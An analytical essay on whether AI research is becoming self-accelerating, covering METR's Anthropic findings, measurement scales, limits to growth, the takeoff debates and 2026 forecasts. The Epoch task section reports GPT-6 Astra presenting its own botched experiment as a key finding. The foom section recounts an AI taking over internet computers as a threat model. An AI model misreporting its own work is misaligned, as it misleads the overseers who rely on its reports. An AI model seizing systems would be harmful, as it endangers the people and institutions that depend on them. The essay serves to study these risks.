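The tenfold estimate covers everything developers do to improve a model, including post-training. If it is right, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough to make the loop self-sustaining, but 4 per cent would fall short in every row. Because the result depends on such uncertain estimates, the calculation is most useful as a list of what companies should measure. Its conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess for the period up to mid-2026. The calculation concerns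 progress on benchmarks, which AI could speed up without improving as quickly at broader kinds of work.

### The sceptical reading

On 27 September, Noah Smith's blog published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a guest essay in which the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) counts the essay among the main contributions to the debate.

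The evidence public in September fit that conclusion. Anthropic had denied that AI was doubling its pace, OpenAI had cautioned that progress would lag behind its measures of activity, and Cunningham and colleagues had just estimated that the feedback was below the threshold. The scores of Anthropic's released models also allowed an undramatic explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) expects rapid self-improvement, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change in the rate of progress. That jump could be due to size, since Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, and a company gets the benefit of moving to a larger class only once.

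METR's assessment, published less than six weeks after Naam's essay, makes a single jump much less plausible. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, because they continued to improve at the faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test this and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well, but only if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before, which is a smaller acceleration than METR's but still substantial.

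A stronger objection is that Anthropic did speed up, but AI agents may not have been the reason. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the best ECI score across the industry had already begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's speed-up might likewise have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which it adopted later than OpenAI.

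Other data fit this explanation. Epoch AI took four measures of AI capability and tested whether steady or accelerating curves better predicted results it had held back. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. The explanation would also explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer, since the others had sped up earlier. METR suggests instead that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

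Growth can also seem to accelerate when the leading company changes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and the total grew faster partly because Anthropic had become a larger share of it.

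To answer nostalgebraist, METR would have to argue that other factors may have started Anthropic's acceleration but AI now sustains it. The reasons for believing this are redacted. The faster pace has lasted, but that isn't enough to show that AI sustains it, because OpenAI's models also kept improving at their new rate after 2024, when agents could contribute little. The evidence that Anthropic's pace has risen is therefore much better than the public evidence that AI caused 80 per cent of the rise.

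Naam's conclusion holds even if the pace has doubled, because five years of progress would still take two and a half years, which is far from an intelligence explosion. But the pace may keep rising, which would weaken the sceptical view. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If reasoning training caused the change, progress at Anthropic should continue at about its present rate, as it did at OpenAI. If AI assistance caused it, the rate should climb again as the models improve, and OpenAI, whose researchers now rely on agents just as heavily, should speed up a second time.

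## How far an explosion could go, and in which abilities

METR measured Anthropic's acceleration in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so "twice as fast" means gaining points twice as fast. If a point near the top of the index stood for half as much improvement as a point lower down, Anthropic's pace would hardly have changed. Ruling this out would require an agreed scale of intelligence, which doesn't exist.

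### The same progress on different scales

Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and so about which abilities to count and how to weight them. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from worst to best, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are. A philosophical paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argues against even ranking them, because neither excellence at one kind of task nor an obvious blunder shows whether a system has broad ability.

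In chess, the choice of distances determines the shape of progress, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of what Ord considers a more basic quantity, a player's strength. Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points a year and keeps playing an opponent that was its equal at the start, with no draws:

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
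| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its share of wins hardly rises after the eighth year.

The choice of scale can even produce a singularity. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. It fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months, once in 100 after nine, and never after ten. Its accuracy rises in a straight line to 100 per cent, but the time between failures follows the same hyperbolic curve as Bostrom's explosive equation and reaches infinity after ten months. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different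 one.

METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. Ord argues that an infinite horizon would only mean that a system completes tasks like those in METR's suite with perfect reliability, whatever their length. The system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

So whether AI is growing faster than exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. If A follows Ord's double exponential, its logarithm grows exponentially. Switching from a quantity to its logarithm can't add or remove a singularity, because the two go to infinity at the same time. This is more useful to theorists than to forecasters, who only ever see a finite stretch of the curve.

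Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score. On that scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is almost nine million times as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. That ratio means little by itself, but the result of their test for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't depend on how they scale capability. ECI points are easier to interpret in terms of training compute, because each doubling of compute has added about the same number of points across many orders of magnitude. The best reading of METR's result is therefore that Anthropic's yearly progress is now equivalent to about twice as many doublings of training compute as before.

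Some claims about AI progress need no scale because they compare how long it takes to reach the same level. Suppose AI reaches in six months a level that people working alone would have reached in five years. That claim holds on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. But nobody can observe how fast people would have progressed without AI, so researchers have to estimate it by extending an old trend, which requires a scale.

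Economists mostly avoid these problems by modelling efficiency. Ord observes that such models describe an explosion in the supply of AI labour, and that there is still no adequate model of an explosion in intelligence itself. He thinks the efficiency models may set a lower bound, since AI could also make its successors smarter.

### Where growth could stop

Jones's equation has no ceiling, because ideas get harder to find in it but never run out. Ord shows how to add a ceiling, K, by subtracting a term that starts out tiny:

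dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

If the ceiling K is a million times the starting level, A can grow 10,000-fold before its growth rate falls by 1 per cent, so for most of the climb the curve looks just like one with no ceiling.

Most of the ceilings Ord lists are well below perfect intelligence. The best possible neural network might still get much less out of its chips than some other kind of program. Some algorithms may have little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already reach 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Nobody knows how far today's software as a whole is from its limit.

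A fixed stock of chips could also impose a ceiling on software. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past advances paid off mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until the developer gets more chips. They also suggest a more hopeful reading, that researchers looked for methods suited to ever-larger computers because computers were in fact getting larger. With the supply of chips fixed, they might look for, and find, methods of a different kind.

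Silicon chips have a limit, and even the best possible one may do far less computation than physics allows with the same energy and material. Energy and matter are limited too. The Sun is one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and if a civilisation spread outwards, its resources could grow at most with the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. A lack of training data could stop progress much sooner in some fields, because a lot of what skilled people know depends on context or has never been put into words.

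Intelligence can also achieve only so much. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn facts it couldn't deduce, and could lose at chess if it had to start without a queen. In chaotic systems, extra ability helps very little. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only 20 days.

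Ord adds that an explosion could stall before any of these points because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and the result would not necessarily be all-knowing or perfectly rational.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He held that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, much as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output.

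Chollet also argued that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Smarter components are harder to coordinate, and scientists have to study for longer and specialise more narrowly as knowledge grows. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, and concluded that self-improving systems tend to improve at a steady rate or level off.

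Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that most of those problems come from worlds without patterns. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no guide to the next toss. In the real world, patterns usually continue, and some methods handle more of them than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance suits only a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, which gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which Laplace's rule misses because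 it ignores the order of the tosses.

Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs experience of its environment but denied that it must need a lot. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go and surpassed all human knowledge of the game after three days of playing against itself. This supports Yudkowsky's view for Go, where a computer can simulate the whole environment, but Chollet's point still applies to environments that a computer can't fully simulate. AI research falls in between, since agents can run code in seconds but have to wait for chips and training runs. Applied to AI research, Chollet's argument about environments is therefore largely the same as the argument about experimental compute.

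Yudkowsky answered the friction argument by pointing to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite countless bottlenecks. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, which would still be a huge change. He largely agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear but blamed bureaucracy, without much evidence. Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas get harder to find is a better explanation, but it doesn't support Chollet's conclusion, because computer chips kept improving exponentially anyway. Friction does slow research, but whether it stops an explosion depends on how fast the supply of AI researchers grows.

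Chollet's later work makes the strongest claim in his essay harder to defend. Ord summarises Chollet's 2019 view as saying that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide range of skills efficiently, so it should be measured as capability per unit of input, counting data, compute and built-in knowledge. On this definition intelligence still depends on a range of tasks, but one system can have more of it than another, and the definition doesn't cap it at the human level.

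Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the first of the ARC tests, which present unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3. According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, the team behind the test called this a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it didn't prove general intelligence. To judge the model's intelligence by Chollet's definition, one would also have to know how much training it needed to reach that score.

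### Acceleration in some abilities only

An explosion could also be uneven across abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so an AI system that was superb at making training more efficient could keep the loop going even if it never got better at managing a hospital.

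In their model, AI research accelerates if the exponent p, the total strength of the feedback, is above 1. Broad capabilities also accelerate only if p + d is above 1, where d measures how their benefit from better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. Suppose p is 1.2 and d is −0.3. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its percentage growth rate rises by 15 per cent, but broad capabilities respond 19 per cent less to any further improvement. The growth rate of broad capabilities therefore falls by about 7 per cent with each doubling, even though AI researchers would experience an explosion in their own field.

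Benefits could shrink like this because developers can't easily train AI on work that a program can't grade. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce a system that excels in fields where a program can't grade the results.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such a clean division is a strong simplification. A narrow system trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either discovery could quickly improve its broader abilities. A narrow acceleration could also have serious effects by itself. For example, success at breaking into software is easy to check because an attack either works or fails. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox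 browser for about $1,000 each, using fixes that hadn't yet reached users to identify the weaknesses.

### Mathematics, code and office work in 2026

Progress in 2026 has been fastest where machines can check the answers. GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems, then scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

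A single index hides differences even among checkable abilities. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the ECI by subject:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

The model that led overall was behind in software engineering, which is probably the more useful of the two for AI research.

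Epoch AI tested how well AI does less tidy work by giving models tasks from its own employees' jobs. In the first round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that needed judgement. Even after being shown many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered to read easily.

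A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met the easier standards, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

In the second round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to judge its own research.

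These results support the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities, but they don't show that broad capabilities have stopped improving. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two are roughly level on the ECI. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's gained nothing, so a higher index score may or may not come with better judgement. AI failed every task partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

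Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reached a similar view after using the model before its release. Mollick's standard is matching most human experts on most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets it. The remaining gaps are within tasks the model otherwise does well, and are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier systems.

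Some of those gaps are in AI research. In Epoch's first round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automated laboratory that made such mistakes would waste scarce chips and could build its next model on a false result. A fast but narrow explosion is possible only if AI research can do without the judgement that today's models lack, or if automatic checks can replace it. Otherwise an explosion could not start until models had better judgement, and it would then probably extend to many more abilities.

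## How fast it would be: scenarios and forecasts

Suppose AI does become able to do all of AI research. Progress might then leap ahead inside one company, spread through the whole economy, run for a while and fizzle, or hardly speed up at all. Each outcome follows from different assumptions about the feedback loop:

| Scenario | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | One project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within days or months | Each gain helps produce the next almost at once, and rivals can't copy it |
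| Growth across a trading economy | Growth speeds up for many companies together | Progress needs many small insights, which leak out or change hands |
| Continuous but fast takeoff | Weaker AI transforms the economy a few years before superhuman AI arrives | Somebody always builds a slightly worse version first |
| Software explosion that fizzles | Several years of progress fit into one, and then progress slows | Automation gives research a large push, but software has limits |
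| No acceleration | Progress continues at about its present pace or slows | Ideas get harder to find too quickly, or people and chips hold research up |

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the sudden jump

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about the sudden jump. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

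Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

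The closest real case Hanson knew was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and a working system of linked documents. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a small team of AI minds.

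Yudkowsky replied that the right comparison was with the evolution of brains, which let one species take over the world. He thought the main difference was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't make the engineer cleverer, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer for the next round. He added that an AI could take over badly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why past wins would help an AI win again more than they would help a team of people with tools.

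Hanson also argued that fast growth needn't favour a single winner. The earliest form of life left no trace of any rival, but the first farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over their competitors. He attributed the smaller advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because competitors had come to share standards. Companies that buy from one another also share their gains, since one company's success brings its suppliers more orders. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the development of mechanical gears, then the steam engine, then the railway, as many people's inventions built on one another over decades.

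Companies now use each new model to help build its successor, much as Yudkowsky described. But those companies employ thousands of people, buy their chips from others and have close competitors, so AI development looks more like the economy Hanson described than like a lone project. Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, had become general sooner than he had led Hanson to expect. A sudden jump is still possible if one company starts to pull ahead faster than its rivals can copy its advances.

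### A continuous but fast takeoff

Progress towards powerful AI could be both smooth and fast. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the better one, so somebody will build it first. He therefore expected very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI. He expected the weaker kind to raise economic growth to perhaps 50 per cent a year, and the stronger kind to raise it to 100 per cent a few years later.

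To make the claim testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The research group AI Impacts checked whether history had always followed this pattern, with each doubling preceded by one that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, though estimates of output that far back are very rough.

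People called this a slow takeoff, which was misleading because Christiano expected AI to change the world earlier than Yudkowsky did. In a review of an earlier model by Tom Davidson, Astral Codex Ten compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly lower than the one beside it but the descent is still terrifying. Davidson's model predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

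World output would have to grow by an average of 19 per cent a year to double in four years, and it now grows by about 3 per cent. Yet in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, if nobody slows down. If that happened, it would come before the economic upheaval that he had expected first. AI abilities could still have improved continuously, because economic output can lag far behind them when companies use their best systems for research and sell weaker ones.

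### Simulating a software explosion

In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought simulated what would happen after AI took over all the research at one company. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They also assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that people never pause the work to check on safety. Under these assumptions, the simulation depends mainly on three quantities.

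1. **Initial speed-up.** This is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. In one survey, five researchers guessed that AI progress overall would be 2 to 20 times as fast, which works out at about 10 times for software alone. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, to be cautious.
2. **Returns to research.** These decide whether progress then speeds up or slows down. The value of r here already allows for a fixed supply of compute for experiments. They start from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, raise it to 4 because better training also makes AI more capable, and then cut it to 1.2, mostly because the stock of chips would no longer grow.
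3. **Distance to the limits of software.** They guess that training could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before nothing more was possible. At the recent pace, that would be 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Recently each doubling has taken about three months, so with a speed-up of 8 the first takes about 11 days. Each doubling then takes

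2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much the pace rises when the amount of AI labour doubles. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, each doubling is at first about 3 per cent shorter than the last. But r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Once r drops below 1, progress slows, and the explosion eventually fizzles out.

With every input at its median, software would bring about 4.4 years of AI progress in the first year. The next table changes one input at a time to the ends of its range and keeps the others at their medians:

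| Input | Range | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 to 11 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of progress | 6 to 16 | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| Effect of extra labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 to 4.5 |

So r matters most, followed by the initial speed-up. When Davidson and Houlden drew all four inputs at random, more than three years of progress happened within one year in about 60 per cent of runs, and more than ten years in about 20 per cent. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

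The 60 per cent depends little on the feedback loop. If the pace jumped when AI took over and then stayed constant, three years of progress in one would require software to improve six times as fast as before, and 60 per cent of the assumed range for the initial speed-up lies above six. Ten years in one would require a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17 per cent chance. The full simulation gives almost the same answers, 57 and 18 per cent, because the runs in which feedback speeds up progress roughly balance those in which progress slows down. Feedback matters much more for short bursts. In 12 per cent of runs, ten years of progress fits into four months, which would require a speed-up of 60 and so couldn't happen through the initial jump alone.

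The initial speed-up, which is based on a few researchers' guesses and a simple formula, is therefore the weak point of the headline result. The estimate could also be too high because weaker AI would already have made many of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion held when they tested one version in which automation arrives gradually and another in which each new model needs fresh training, but they say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers. The assumption that labour can partly replace experiments is harder to test, and if it is wrong, the first year could bring much less progress.

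Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have doubted that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is about one year of overall AI progress at the pace Davidson and Houlden assume. Bostrom, by contrast, thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. That would require far more than the familiar kind of software progress.

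### Researchers and forecasters in 2025

AI researchers disagree more about how fast recursive self-improvement would be than about whether it could happen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

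In sixteen interviews, people also raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

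The interviewees explained this divide in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another fail, though some mentioned that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. One professor said that in academia "skepticism is like a cultural thing". Interviewees often reported that their colleagues agreed with them, so the 25 interviews may contain fewer than 25 independent opinions.

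The sample can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, so someone could agree that it was possible without agreeing that growth rates would keep rising.

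In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, for numerical forecasts. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean AI progress had become three times as fast.

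| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress three times as fast before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | above 18% | below 0.5% |

These are the median answers. The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving in a year, and disasters on the scale of Covid. The specialists and superforecasters nearly agreed about the pace of AI progress once they assumed that AI could do long, open-ended research. They still disagreed about how AI would affect the world, even when METR told them to assume progress was ten times as fast. Specialists tended to take a threefold acceleration as a sign of artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the damage. The medians could easily have been different,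 because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This track record is a good reason to give the superforecasters' 8 per cent less weight. It is weaker evidence about energy use and disasters, since a person can misjudge AI and still be right about how slowly power stations get built.

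### From "AI 2027" to November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion, with one ending in which the developers slow down and another in which they race on. It draws on past trends, war games, expert advice and Daniel Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

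A research supplement estimated the speed of the takeoff from how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, and how much AI would speed them up along the way. A gap that would take people ten years would take about five weeks if research ran 100 times as fast. The supplement put the speed-up at 5 times for an AI that matches the best programmers and 417 times for one that surpasses the best researchers, so the later steps go by very quickly. Using its own model, Forethought put the chance of an explosion faster than the supplement's median at only about 20 per cent.

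Kokotajlo and several co-authors now work as the AI Futures Project and revise their forecasts every few months. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lose all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but changed their method. They had been extrapolating METR's time horizons, but no one knew what horizon an automated coder would have. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

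The forecast dates moved much earlier on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

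They reached the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing value of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
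| Keep only runs of their own model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

METR's figures imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the August version of the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of such a large speed-up so early was less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Either something very unlikely had happened, or the model was wrong, or METR's figure was too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion, so the February date comes from a model that had just failed a test. That date also moves later if the model is made to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Most of the other methods are simpler and leave out any further acceleration from automation, which makes their dates later than they would be if it were included.

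Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that forecasters changed their forecasts too much. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Doubling the growth of experimental compute could by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast, in which case AI labour would explain less of the acceleration.

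Tadepalli also rejects the gains that Anthropic's staff reported, which reached 12-fold in informal emoji polls. If AI made every researcher even seven times as fast, the same model implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice. The median answer was to give up 40 per cent of their colleagues, or 30 per cent of their team's compute, to keep the latest models, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. However, the question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so this figure excludes any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

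The strongest of these objections is that METR measured progress towards automated AI research, which doesn't show how quickly an automated researcher could take the last step and produce AI that outdoes experts in medicine, law or management. Forecasters who expect a shortage of data from those fields to hold AI back have little reason to change their minds because of Anthropic's acceleration.

Patel also changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides the data from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic, his main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In about three years AI went from unreliable addition of four-digit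 numbers to solving a Millennium Prize problem, without learning to ask deep new questions. Patel argues that mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but an AI company mostly wants whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, so persistent search through well-defined problems should be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics.

Cindy Wu objected that someone must first define the measure that the search improves, and that turning vague goals into measures an AI can't game is most of the work. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and that methods developed for one measure often help with others. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation and later used it to generate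 images. This is a good answer for training methods, where researchers have used such measures for years, but it is less convincing for deciding which expensive experiment to run next, because no test can score that choice until long afterwards.

### How much evidence the forecasts share

By mid-November, several well-known forecasters had moved in the same direction within days of one another. Their agreement is not strong confirmation, because most of them were reacting to METR's report. Lifland and colleagues call the report their biggest single source, and it is the first piece of evidence in Patel's essay. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", for working with him on large parts of the essay. If METR overestimated AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration, all of these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

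The forecasts also share inputs and methods. Davidson and Houlden used speed-up estimates from the "AI 2027" supplement to choose their own range, and the AI Futures Project now uses a simple model of Davidson's as one of its methods. That model's 2027 estimate assumes that a software-only singularity happens, so it can't be evidence that one will. Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had based their expectations on METR's time horizons, which the AI Futures Project also used.

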